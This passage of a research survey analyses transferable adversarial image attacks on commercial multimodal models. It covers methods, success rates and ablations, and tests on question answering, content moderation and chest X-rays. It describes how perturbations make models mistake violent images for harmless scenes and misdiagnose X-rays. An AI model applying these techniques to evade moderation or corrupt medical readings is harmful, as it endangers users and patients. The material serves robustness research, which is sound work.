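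Other experiments also found that an encoder's effect depended on the target model. When Li and colleagues removed the encoder with 32-pixel patches from M-Attack, success fell from 26 to 3 percent on Claude 3.5 but hardly changed on GPT-4o. Removing the encoder with 14-pixel patches cut success from 95 to 66 percent on GPT-4o and from 78 to 39 percent on Gemini 2.0. Jia and colleagues ran AttackVLM with one encoder at a time. On the two Claude models, the attack succeeded on 5 and 7 percent of pictures with the encoder that uses 32-pixel patches, and on about 1 percent or less with the others. On GPT-4o, it succeeded less often with that encoder than with the others.

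(In the same test, the encoder with 14-pixel patches alone reached 40 percent on GPT-4o at the 0.5 threshold. Li and colleagues had measured 2 percent for the same attack and encoder at the easier threshold of 0.3. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the older attacks may have been less hopeless than the usual comparisons imply.)

Explanations for why Claude was different are guesses. Li and colleagues suggest that it relies more on the overall structure of a picture, which encoders with large patches preserve better, and less on fine detail. Claude's own encoder may have used coarse patches, or Anthropic may have resized pictures in a way that blurred fine patterns. The finding covers Claude 3.5 and 3.7 and may not hold for later versions.

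Zhao and colleagues settled on a mix of patch sizes, using four CLIP encoders, two with 32-pixel patches and one each with 16 and 14. With this mixture, M-Attack-V2 reached 99 percent on GPT-4o, 97 percent on Gemini 2.5 and 67 percent on Claude 3.7. Including the finer encoders barely lowered the result on Claude, so a single perturbation can evidently hold coarse and fine versions of the same content.

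### Encoders trained in other ways

All the surrogates in M-Attack and FOA-Attack are CLIP encoders, so their perturbations could in principle exploit a weakness that only CLIP encoders share. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) fitted one open language model with different vision encoders, all hardened against adversarial images, and tested whether perturbations made for one combination worked on another. The results support this concern, because perturbations transferred well between CLIP-based encoders but poorly between encoder families, and sharing a language model made little difference. The attacks were untargeted and the encoders specially hardened, so the results may not carry over to targeted attacks on ordinary encoders, but they suggest that the vision encoder largely determines where an attack will work.

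Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, therefore used encoders with three kinds of training. MPCAttack combines CLIP with DINOv2 and with the encoder of InternVL3, an open multimodal model whose vision encoder trained together with a language model. It scales each encoder's embedding to length 1, joins the three into one long list z, and minimises

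L = −log [ e^(s_t/(ωτ)) / ( e^(s_t/τ) + e^(s_s/τ) ) ]

where s_t is the cosine similarity between the altered picture's z and the target's, and s_s its similarity to the source's. The constants τ and ω control how sharply the loss responds and how much the pull towards the target counts. In addition to pulling the picture towards the dog, this objective pushes it away from the panda. Captions that InternVL3 writes for the two pictures also enter into the CLIP part.

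When the three parts of each joint list have length 1, the cosine similarity between two joint lists is the average of the three separate cosine similarities. So although Li, Xu and colleagues present the joint list as an advance on earlier methods, which treated each encoder separately and then combined the results, any improvement more likely comes from the choice of encoders, the captions or the push away from the source.

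It works better than FOA-Attack in their tests, with an average success rate of 63 percent on four closed models compared with 48 percent, but the two attacks differ in several ways. Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by adding the InternVL3 and DINOv2 encoders to M-Attack-V2 and changing nothing else. Success rose from 60 to 73 percent on GPT-6 Astra and from 61 to 75 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol. With 100 pairs of pictures, neither increase would be very convincing alone, but together they make it likely that variety in training helps.

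Using varied encoders doesn't make up for an attack's other weaknesses, however. In the same experiments, MPCAttack reached only 48 percent on GPT-6 Astra and 38 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol despite its varied encoders, less than M-Attack-V2 did with CLIP encoders alone. Replacing one of the four CLIP encoders with a DINOv2 encoder also brought no clear benefit on the older closed models, though success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were already too high to improve much.

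Perturbations computed only on DINOv2 encoders, which were trained without captions, made GPT-4o report related content for 91 percent of pictures. This is perhaps the most surprising result in the patch-size table. The attacks do not seem to depend on how CLIP connects pictures with words, and encoders with very different training seem to pick up much of the same visual content.

### Late layers and agreement between encoders

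An encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, each revising the previous layer's embeddings. Most attacks use only the output of the last layer, because that is where CLIP's training compares pictures with captions. Nie and colleagues found that some slightly earlier layers resemble a victim's encoder at least as closely as the last layer does. O-Attack therefore averages the similarity to the target over a block of late layers, the last 15 in the largest CLIP encoder and the last four in the smaller ones. It leaves out the early layers, where pictures and texts do not yet line up, because Nie and colleagues argue that these would add noise. Wang and colleagues instead pick layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the last layer's.

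O-Attack also rewards agreement. At each step it scores the altered picture on several crops with every surrogate, and then maximises

μ̂ − λσ̂²

where μ̂ is the mean of the scores, σ̂² their variance and λ the weight of the penalty. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three surrogates and another scores 0.5 on all three. Both have a mean of 0.5, so the ordinary objective cannot separate them. The first has a variance of 0.08, however, and with λ = 1 its total falls to 0.42 while the second keeps its 0.5.

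To explain why agreement should help on an unknown model, Nie and colleagues treat the victim as a reweighted mixture of the conditions the attacker sampled. If κ measures how far the victim's weights are from the attacker's equal ones, the expected score on the victim is at least

μ − √κ σ

In the example, a victim that behaves like an equal mix of the second and third surrogates has κ = 0.5. The bound for the uneven perturbation is then 0.5 − √0.5 × √0.08 = 0.3, which equals the score that perturbation would get. The even perturbation would still score 0.5. The argument depends on the victim resembling some mixture of the surrogates, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not guarantee success on an arbitrary unseen model.

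Two more components complete the method. O-Attack randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the computation, a technique called dropout, so that the perturbation can't rely on any one part. It also moves the picture's embedding towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source. The ablation gives average success rates on six closed models at the 0.5 threshold:

| Agreement objective | Late layers | Captions | Dropout | Average success |
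|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | 59.8% |
| yes | no | yes | no | 60.7% |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 71.2% |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 64.2% |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 81.4% |

M-Attack averaged 39.7 percent on the same models. The late layers account for the difference of about 10 points between the second row and the third. Captions add less than a point when the attack uses only the last layer, but removing them from the full method lowers the result by 17 points. Perhaps captions help only when the attack can use them across many layers.

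The 20 points between M-Attack and the first row are harder to interpret because that version differs from M-Attack in more than the reward for agreement. O-Attack also normally averages over ten crops per step, which M-Attack-V2 had already shown to be useful. Reducing the number of crops from ten to three lowered the full method's average from 81 to 72 percent. Setting λ to zero and keeping everything else the same would show the agreement term's effect, but the table doesn't include that test.

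The 10 points credited to dropout may also be an overestimate. Nie and colleagues tried four schedules for how much of the encoder to switch off. Three gave averages between 73 and 76 percent, only slightly better than the 71 percent without dropout, and the fourth, which became the standard setting, gave 81 percent. Choosing the best of several settings by its results on the victim models tends to exaggerate its advantage, so the typical benefit of dropout may be nearer to 3 or 4 points.

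O-Attack does better with more surrogates, but with diminishing returns. It averaged 60 percent with a single CLIP encoder, 70 or 75 percent with two (depending on the pair), 81 percent with three and 82 percent with four. Even with one surrogate, it did better than FOA-Attack, which scored 46 percent with three, so a method can avoid much of the overfitting without a large collection of models.

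### What the transferable perturbations contain

The ablations strongly support one part of the explanation, that a perturbation transfers better when it has to work under many conditions at once. Cropping, mixing patch sizes, adding encoders and using several layers all add such conditions, and nearly all of them improved transfer. Whole-image matching, which imposes the fewest conditions, fit the surrogates best but did worst on the closed models.

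The other part of the explanation, that the perturbation carries recognisable content from the target, rests more on looking at pictures. Several teams have published perturbations with the contrast turned up. Li and colleagues show that encoders with small patches produce fine details, while those with large patches preserve overall shapes. They also show that AttackVLM's perturbations contain almost nothing recognisable. Nie and colleagues give examples in which O-Attack's perturbations show contours of objects in the target. These pictures fit the explanation, but each team finds its own perturbations the most meaningful. Jia and colleagues describe FOA-Attack's patterns as structured and M-Attack's as noisier, while Nie and colleagues describe both as more fragmented than O-Attack's.

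The failure of very small crops suggests that transfer depends on a pattern's content, not just on whether the pattern survives cropping and averaging. Very small crops impose even more varied conditions than large ones, but they often leave out the target's subject. Removing both the averaging and the similar photographs that keep M-Attack-V2's goal on the right subject also lowered success, though the combined test doesn't show how much the photographs contributed.

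Whether the target is recognisable in a perturbation also depends on the encoder. In perturbations computed with 14-pixel patches, the target was highly recognisable to GPT-4o but barely recognisable to Claude 3.7. A more direct test would be to show people the perturbation alone, with the source image removed and the contrast raised, and ask them to pick the target from a set of photographs. If the perturbations they matched correctly were also the ones that misled the most models, the case that recognisable content makes the attacks transfer would be much stronger.

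## Success rates on closed models from 2025 to late 2026

M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2025, succeeded on 95 of 100 image pairs with GPT-4o, 78 with Gemini 2.0 and 29 with Claude 3.5. Later attacks have misled newer models from all three companies, but GPT has become harder to mislead while Claude has become much easier. Success rates for the same attack can also differ greatly between two teams' tests.

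The table lists the main results in time order. Every attack used a perturbation budget of 16/255. The "bar" is the success threshold for the judge's similarity rating.

| Date | Attack | Pairs | Bar | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | M-Attack | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | 2.0: 78% | 3.5: 29% |
| May 2025 | FOA-Attack | 100 | 0.5 | GPT-4o: 81% | – | 3.5: 16% |
| Feb. 2026 | M-Attack-V2 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5: 100% | 2.5 Pro: 97% | 4.0: 30% |
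| May 2026 | FRA-Attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 45% | – | – |
| Sept. 2026 | O-Attack | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77% | 3.1: 81% | 4.6: 82% |
| Oct. 2026 | IAU-FOA | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.6: 56–61% | 3.7 Flash: 81% | Opus 5: 76% |
| Late 2026 | M-Attack-V2, revised paper | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol: 61% | 3.8 Flash: 95% | Sonnet 5.5: 97% |
| Late 2026 | VISTA, no queries to the victim | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5: 93% | 3.5 Flash: 81% | Sonnet 4.6: 64% |
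| Late 2026 | VISTA, with queries to the victim | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5: 97% | 3.5 Flash: 85% | Sonnet 4.6: 70% |

M-Attack-V2 appears twice because Zhao and colleagues switched to newer victim models when they revised their paper. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* introduced IAU-FOA, the successor to FOA-Attack. VISTA produced the example in which three models described a panda as a dog.

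Rows with different success thresholds are not directly comparable. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, the success rate of the version of VISTA that queries the victim model fell from 97 to 69 percent on GPT-5 and from 70 to 31 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. O-Attack's 77 percent on GPT-5.4 is therefore a stronger result than it looks next to the near-perfect scores on GPT-5.

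O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1 percent on ten models that Nie and colleagues call frontier commercial models, ranging from 62 percent on MiMo V2.5 to 86 percent on Grok 4.3. They also describe four of the ten (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight, so this is not quite an average over closed models. Excluding those four would not make the attack look weaker, since GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 alone average 81 percent.

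IAU-FOA had an average success rate of 66.7 percent on five models released shortly before its developers tested them in August 2026, compared with 45 percent for MPCAttack and 42 percent for M-Attack-V2. Three of the five models were versions of GPT-5.6, which were the hardest to attack. Weighting each company equally would raise IAU-FOA's average to about 72 percent.

### GPT and Claude change places

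In the first results, Claude was by far the hardest of the three to mislead, but by late 2026 GPT was the hardest. The first and last rows of the table come from different attacks, so the change is clearest in the results of a single attack. M-Attack's success rate on GPT fell from 95 percent of pairs with GPT-4o to 40 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol, while its rate on Claude rose from 29 percent with Claude 3.5 to 85 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

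All four figures come from 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3, and largely from the same research group, but the group changed its judge from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol. A stricter or more lenient judge would have moved both companies' rates in the same direction. The rates moved in opposite directions, so the change of judge can't explain the reversal.

The pattern is the same at the higher threshold of 0.5. On GPT-4o, M-Attack exceeded it on 61 percent of 1,000 pairs. On GPT-5.4, three teams each tested 1,000 pairs and measured rates between 22 and 29 percent. On Claude, the rate rose from 10 percent with version 3.5 (on 100 pairs) to 43 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 54 percent with Opus 4.8.

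The drop came somewhere between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, since GPT-5 was still as easy to mislead as GPT-4o. M-Attack reached 98 percent on GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 96 percent in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. Claude also seems to have changed between versions 4.0 and 4.6. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on only 30 percent of pairs with Claude 4.0, but on 63 to 76 percent with Claude 4.6 at the higher bar.

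Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reported the target's content in unusual detail. Under M-Attack-V2, it mentioned all of the target's hand-written keywords for 48 percent of pictures, compared with 20 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 16 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. In 2025, M-Attack achieved this for only 13 percent of pictures on GPT-4o, then the easiest of the three victim models to fool.

The evidence that GPT is now the hardest to attack is limited because Zhao and colleagues left Claude out of their 1,000-pair test. The 97 percent success rate on Sonnet 5.5 comes from only 100 pairs and would probably fall a little on a larger set, as the other models' rates did. But M-Attack-V2 succeeded only 52 to 61 percent of the time on the three GPT-6 models in the larger test, so a small drop for Claude would not close the gap. The rates on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at 88 and 97 percent in that test.

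GPT is the hardest of the best-known models to attack, but the hardest of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested was Seed 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance. M-Attack succeeded on 13 percent of pairs with Seed 2.0, and O-Attack on 49 percent. Newer versions of GPT have not always been harder to attack. IAU-FOA did slightly better on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4 (70 against 67 percent), but worse on all three versions of GPT-5.6.

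### Success at smaller budgets

The attacks succeed much less often when the perturbation budget is cut from the usual 16/255 to 8/255 or 4/255. The rates below use 100 pairs and a success threshold of 0.3, and the VISTA rows are for the version that queries the victim model.

| Attack and victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
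| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| VISTA on GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| VISTA on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% or less | 70% |

(The 68 percent on GPT-6 Astra is from a separate run and is higher than the 60 percent in Zhao and colleagues' main results.)

When each colour value can change by at most 4/255, or about 1.6 percent of its range, the attacks do not work reliably on any of these models, though Grok 4.7's responses still included related content more than half the time. Some of the lowest figures may reflect only chance resemblance.

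Lowering the perturbation limit reduces the success rate of the older M-Attack more than that of its successor, M-Attack-V2. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack's rate fell from 40 percent at 16/255 to 23 percent at 8/255 and 4 percent at 4/255. Much of the progress since 2025 has been in making small perturbations more effective. On Grok 4.7, for example, M-Attack-V2 had a higher success rate at 8/255 than M-Attack had at 16/255.

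Nie and colleagues found a similar decline for O-Attack at the higher success threshold. Its average success rate over six models was 81 percent at a budget of 16/255, 67 percent at 12/255 and 48 percent at 8/255. The rates at 16/255 come from 1,000 pairs, but those at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from 100. If small sets tend to contain easier pairs, the true decline is somewhat steeper.

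Their results also complicate the story about Claude and GPT, because the order of the two depends on the budget:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 at 8/255 | Claude 4.6 at 8/255 | GPT-5.4 at 16/255 | Claude 4.6 at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 16% | 4% | 29% | 43% |
| FOA-Attack | 14% | 6% | 35% | 50% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 23% | 47% | 76% |
| MPCAttack | 25% | 10% | 44% | 77% |
| O-Attack | 52% | 40% | 77% | 82% |

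All five attacks did worse on Claude than on GPT at 8/255, but better on Claude at 16/255. With about 100 pairs, the smaller differences at 8/255 could be chance, but all five are unlikely to go the same way by chance, and the sharp drop in VISTA's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 8/255 fits the pattern. Attacks on Claude 4.6 seem to have little success with weak perturbations, then improve faster than attacks on GPT-5.4 as the perturbations get stronger.

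So Claude has been shown to be easier to attack than GPT only with large perturbations, at least for these two versions. Zhao and colleagues did not include Claude when they compared perturbation budgets, so it is unknown whether Sonnet 5.5 is still the more resistant model at 8/255.

### Explanations for the reversal

M-Attack stayed the same, so the change in success rates must come from the models or from how the companies prepare images for them. Nobody outside the companies can inspect either, but some experiments narrow down the possibilities.

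One possible explanation for the GPT-6 models' resistance is that their encoders have less in common with the CLIP surrogates than older GPT encoders did. Adding encoders from outside the CLIP family to M-Attack-V2 raised its success rates, which suggests that a poor match accounts for part of the resistance. It does not seem to account for all of it, because even with the extra encoders, M-Attack-V2 reached 73 to 83 percent on the GPT-6 models, compared with 99 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

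O-Attack uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack, yet it raised success on GPT-5.4 from 29 to 77 percent. This is evidence against a deep mismatch between the encoders and GPT-5.4, since the encoders evidently contained the information needed to mislead it and M-Attack extracted that information poorly. Stronger attacks also shrink the difference between the companies' models. Claude 4.6 was 14 points easier to mislead than GPT-5.4 with M-Attack, but only 4 points easier with O-Attack. IAU-FOA likewise cut the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 from 21 points to 7. A larger difference remained in the next generation, where IAU-FOA's success rate was 14 to 20 points higher on Claude Opus 5 than on the versions of GPT-5.6.

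The weaker attacks may have lacked robustness to changes in brightness and colour. IAU-FOA repeatedly brightens, darkens and tints the altered picture while computing the perturbation, so that the pattern has to work under all these conditions. Without this step, success on 100 pairs fell from 81 to 50 percent on GPT-5.4, from 81 to 61 percent on GPT-5.5 and by 26 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only by 8 to 10 points on the two Gemini models. The drop on Claude makes it less likely that the effect comes from OpenAI adjusting the colours of incoming images. More likely, many perturbations depend too closely on exact pixel values, which lowers success more on some models than on others.

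Extra computation raises success rates modestly. When M-Attack-V2 averaged 40 crops at each step instead of 5, its success rate rose from 62 to 70 percent on GPT-6 Astra and from 60 to 70 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain why these rates are lower than on GPT-5, since M-Attack-V2 succeeded on at least 96 percent of pairs with GPT-5 at every reasoning setting, and Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models at low effort.

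Any further explanation is a guess. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI may have trained a new encoder together with the language model, trained on adversarial images, or changed how it resizes pictures. The new encoder or the change in resizing could have made the model more resistant by accident. Zhao and colleagues report that the GPT-6 models are resistant but don't propose a cause.

The change in Claude is just as unclear. Attacks built on surrogates with 14-pixel patches hardly ever worked on Claude 3.7. If Anthropic has since moved to finer patches or higher resolution, these attacks should work on newer versions. They would be easy to test on Sonnet 5.5, and a high success rate there would be good evidence of such a change.

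### The same attack in different hands

The developers of each new attack also test older ones, which gives several independent measurements of the older attacks' success rates. The O-Attack and IAU-FOA tests are the most alike. Both used 1,000 image pairs from the same two photograph collections, 300 steps, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | GPT-5.4, O-Attack tests | GPT-5.4, IAU-FOA tests | Claude 4.6, O-Attack tests | Claude Sonnet 4.6, IAU-FOA tests |
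|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29% | 22% | 43% | 43% |
| FOA-Attack | 35% | 30% | 50% | 47% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 47% | 38% | 76% | 63% |
| MPCAttack | 44% | 39% | 77% | 62% |
| The team's new attack | 77% | 67% | 82% | 74% |

In both sets of tests, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack did about equally well and clearly beat FOA-Attack, which beat M-Attack. Neither of the teams that ran the tests developed M-Attack-V2 or MPCAttack, so the results are good evidence that these two attacks improved on the others.

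The rates themselves are less consistent. The O-Attack tests gave higher figures than the IAU-FOA tests throughout, by up to 15 points. The IAU-FOA tests limited descriptions to 25 words, which leaves less room for details that match the target. They also used the same five surrogates for nearly all the attacks instead of each method's own. The Claude models tested may also differ, since Nie and colleagues call theirs only "Claude 4.6" in their results.

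O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 is 10 points higher than that of IAU-FOA, the other new attack. But the four older attacks also scored an average of 6 points higher in O-Attack's tests than in IAU-FOA's, so most of the lead could come from differences between the two teams' tests. Neither team ran the other's attack.

Results differ much more for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9 percent for M-Attack and 20 percent for FOA-Attack, even though they used the easier threshold of 0.3. The IAU-FOA tests gave 43 and 47 percent at the harder threshold. With 100 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 9 percent figure is 5 to 16 percent, so sampling error does not explain the gap. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results for the same two attacks are within 2 points of Zhao and colleagues'. They must have run the attacks on Claude differently, or their images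 must have reached it differently, but it is unclear how.

M-Attack's success rate depends on its step size, the fixed amount by which it changes the picture each time, and choosing that size is partly a matter of judgment. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack succeeded 46 percent of the time with the smallest step they tried and 87 percent with a larger one. On GPT-6 Luna, its success rate ranged from 21 to 41 percent. Their main results on GPT-6 Luna give 24 percent for M-Attack and 76 percent for M-Attack-V2, a gap that a different step size would have narrowed considerably. On 1,000 pairs, the rates were 32 and 61 percent.

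The program for SSA-CWA reads its images in alphabetical order, so Zhao and colleagues had to make sure they compared each result with the target it was made for. A team that missed this would score results against the wrong targets and conclude that the attack does not work.

The fairness of the rerun is most in doubt for SGHA-Attack, a method from February 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 1 to 4 percent of pairs across six closed models, about the same as AttackVLM from 2023 and no better than chance resemblance might produce. If these results are accurate, it was the least successful new attack of the year.

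But the attack Zhao and colleagues ran differed from the original SGHA-Attack in two ways. The original steers the altered picture with "anchor" images, which its developers made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and have not released. Zhao and colleagues used the official program's fallback, which replaces the anchors with the target picture. They also averaged over three CLIP encoders, while the official program attacks one at a time.

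The change of encoders is probably harmless, because the attack did no better with a single encoder, reaching at most 2 percent on any of the six models. The missing anchors are a more serious problem. Anchors presumably give the attack varied examples of what the target looks like, and Zhao and colleagues regard extra target pictures as one of the two main reasons for M-Attack-V2's success. Using the fallback was reasonable, since it comes from SGHA-Attack's developers. The result is evidence that the method fails without its anchors, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform with them.

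### Attacks that question the victim

Most of the attacks in the first table are meant to work by transfer alone. VISTA has one version that relies only on transfer and another that also queries the victim model, so comparing the two shows how much the queries help.

VISTA first finds which parts of the source picture most affect a multimodal model's interpretation. It covers one region at a time with a grey square and asks the model to describe the picture, to say whether the target is present, and to describe the picture after a misleading hint that the target is there. It then gives a larger share of the perturbation budget to the regions that change the answers most when covered. This takes 121 queries per picture, three for each of 40 covered versions and one to describe the original. The perturbation itself still comes from gradients on eight open encoders.

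In the version that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call VISTA-Victim, the model under attack answers these questions. In VISTA-Proxy, the open model Qwen3-VL answers them, and the victim receives only the finished picture. VISTA-Victim did better on all three victims, but only by 4 points on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 pairs, none of these differences is convincing on its own. Asking a different company's model which regions matter worked nearly as well as asking the victim, so most of VISTA's success is ordinary transfer.

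How much the map of important regions helps depends on the victim. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed it from VISTA-Victim, success fell from 97 to 91 percent on GPT-5 and from 85 to 83 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but from 70 to 19 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that the map is decisive on the most robust victim. That may be right under their conditions, but at a success threshold of 0.5, VISTA-Victim reached only 31 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while plain M-Attack reached 43 percent in the IAU-FOA tests. VISTA's large lead on Claude is hard to interpret until someone explains why older attacks did so much worse on it in the VISTA tests than in the IAU-FOA tests.

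VISTA also conveys fewer details of the target on models that are easier to attack. Its success rate on GPT-5 was about the same as M-Attack's, but GPT-5's answers included at least two of the target's three keywords for 39 percent of VISTA-Victim's pictures and 63 percent of M-Attack's. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 29 and 55 percent. Human ratings support the automatic judge's overall success rates. Three people read 300 answers to VISTA-Proxy's pictures without knowing the judge's verdicts, and the majority rated 78 percent as matching the target, compared with the judge's 79 percent.

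The distinction between pure transfer and using the victim's answers is not entirely clear even for the other attacks. FOA-Attack's second attempt may depend on whether the first one misled the victim. IAU-FOA chose three of its settings by comparing success rates on the closed models themselves, so the method was partly tuned on its victims' answers, although no individual image was improved by querying them.

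Tuning on the victim models seems to have added very little to IAU-FOA's success rate. Its average over six closed models was 86 percent on sets of 100 pairs, the size used for choosing the settings, and 75 percent on 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, whose developers had no part in choosing those settings, also dropped by 10 points each between the small and large tests, so the small set was probably easier.

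## Tests on question answering, content moderation and specialised images

A false description does little harm until someone relies on it, for instance to answer a question, remove a violent picture or read a chest X-ray. The attacks cause large drops in performance on such tasks, but many of the tests count any error as a successful attack, even if the model did not report the content the attacker chose.

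### Questions about a picture

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives two examples in which LLaVA, an open multimodal model, gave completely wrong general descriptions of attacked pictures but still answered most questions about them correctly. The attack targeted the main object in each picture and did more damage when the question concerned that object.

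Newer attacks try to replace the whole scene, so the model should be able to answer fewer questions about the original. Nie and colleagues tested this on 300 photographs from VQA v2, a collection of pictures with questions and human answers. They altered the photographs to make models see 300 other pictures instead, then asked six commercial models about the original scenes.

| Accuracy | Unaltered | M-Attack | O-Attack |
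|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 35.9% | 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 67.6% | 42.3% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 22.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8% | 36.7% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 22.2% | 10.3% |
| Average | 60.7% | 29.3% | 16.1% |

(Without the two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, O-Attack lowered the average from 56.9 to 16.4 percent.)

These scores give partial credit when an answer matches only some of the human answers. When Nie and colleagues required an exact match, the average fell from 50.3 to 12.1 percent. Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.1 scored below 50 percent even on the unaltered photographs, so the scoring may have rejected some reasonable answers.

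Lower accuracy is weaker evidence that the model saw the target than a description of the target would be. Suppose the source shows a panda eating bamboo, the target shows a dog with a bone, and the question is what the animal is eating. "A bone", "a fish" and "I can't tell" are all wrong, but only "a bone" suggests that the model saw the target. Accuracy would also fall if the interference only made the picture hard to read. Testing random noise of the same strength would show how large that effect is, but the comparison does not include it.

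The results for M-Attack suggest that interference matters. In the captioning test, M-Attack made GPT-5.4 report the target's subject on only 29 percent of pairs. If the rate was the same here, and GPT-5.4 got every question about those pictures wrong but answered the rest as accurately as before, its accuracy would have fallen from 69.6 to about 49 percent. It fell to 35.9 percent, so GPT-5.4 probably also gave wrong answers about many pictures whose targets it would not have described. For O-Attack, the same calculation gives about 16 percent, and accuracy was 22 percent, so mistaking the source for the target could explain the whole drop under that attack.

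Models probably still answer some questions correctly because traces of the source image remain. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source image shows a motorboat and the target image shows a field of sheep. Claude 4.6 described three sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. If asked questions about the image, it would have got the scene wrong but might still have named the boat's maker.

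### Unsafe pictures that pass as safe

Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on UnsafeBench, a benchmark for detecting unsafe images. The models had to decide whether each picture contained a given kind of unsafe content (illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content). On average across the four categories, O-Attack lowered the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3 to 9.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7 to 1.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

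The detection rates alone do not prove that the models saw something else, because a picture too garbled to judge might also pass as safe. The models' explanations are better evidence, because in the published examples they describe violent pictures as harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall or a decorated kitchen. These examples were selected, but they are what one would expect from a misperception attack.

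The models misread a violent image as a decorated kitchen, for which "safe" is the right verdict. They seem to have approved it by applying their usual rule, without becoming less willing to refuse. The moderation results therefore do not show that altered images can weaken a model's safety training, because a model that rejected every picture it recognised as violent would still fail this test.

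The test also covers only one direction. It does not measure how often an attacker could make a moderation system remove someone else's harmless picture.

### X-rays and satellite pictures

Most attack research uses ordinary photographs, and perturbations might work less well on X-rays and overhead pictures, which look very different. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering chest X-rays and overhead pictures with M-Attack-V2, using the same targets as in their main experiments. At the success threshold of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 97 percent of the X-rays with GPT-4o, 83 percent with Claude 3.7 and 95 percent with Gemini 2.5. For the overhead pictures, the rates were 93, 73 and 97 percent for the same models in that order.

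Unfamiliar kinds of source images appear to give little protection against the attack. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded more often on X-rays than on ordinary photographs, where its success rate was 67 percent. These tests did not measure whether the attack can produce false diagnoses. A plausible false diagnosis would be harder to notice than a description of a chest X-ray as a child eating cake, which anyone who looks at the X-ray would know is wrong.

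Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, came closer to that case. They took 100 chest X-rays, split evenly among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity (abnormal cloudy areas). Their untargeted attack alters a picture so that its embedding moves away from those of the original picture and its caption, and it concentrates the changes on the regions most relevant to the caption. They asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of the four diagnoses and report that it misdiagnosed 61 percent of the altered X-rays.

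In one case, GPT-4.1 changed its diagnosis from lung opacity to COVID-19. It reported high confidence both times and supported the false diagnosis with detailed findings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions are hard to tell apart even without an attack.

The 61 percent figure is hard to interpret because the case study gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays. With four equally common categories, random guessing would be wrong 75 percent of the time. In their other classification tests, Zhang and colleagues count only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. If they did the same here, 61 percent is a large effect, but the attack may have added much less if the figure includes X-rays that GPT-4.1 would have misdiagnosed anyway.

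*When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of medical errors that look more plausible. In one, GPT-5 still treats the picture as a chest X-ray, but key clinical details in its answer change. But the captions attribute these errors to "adversarial text perturbations", so they are weak evidence about the effects of altering pixels.

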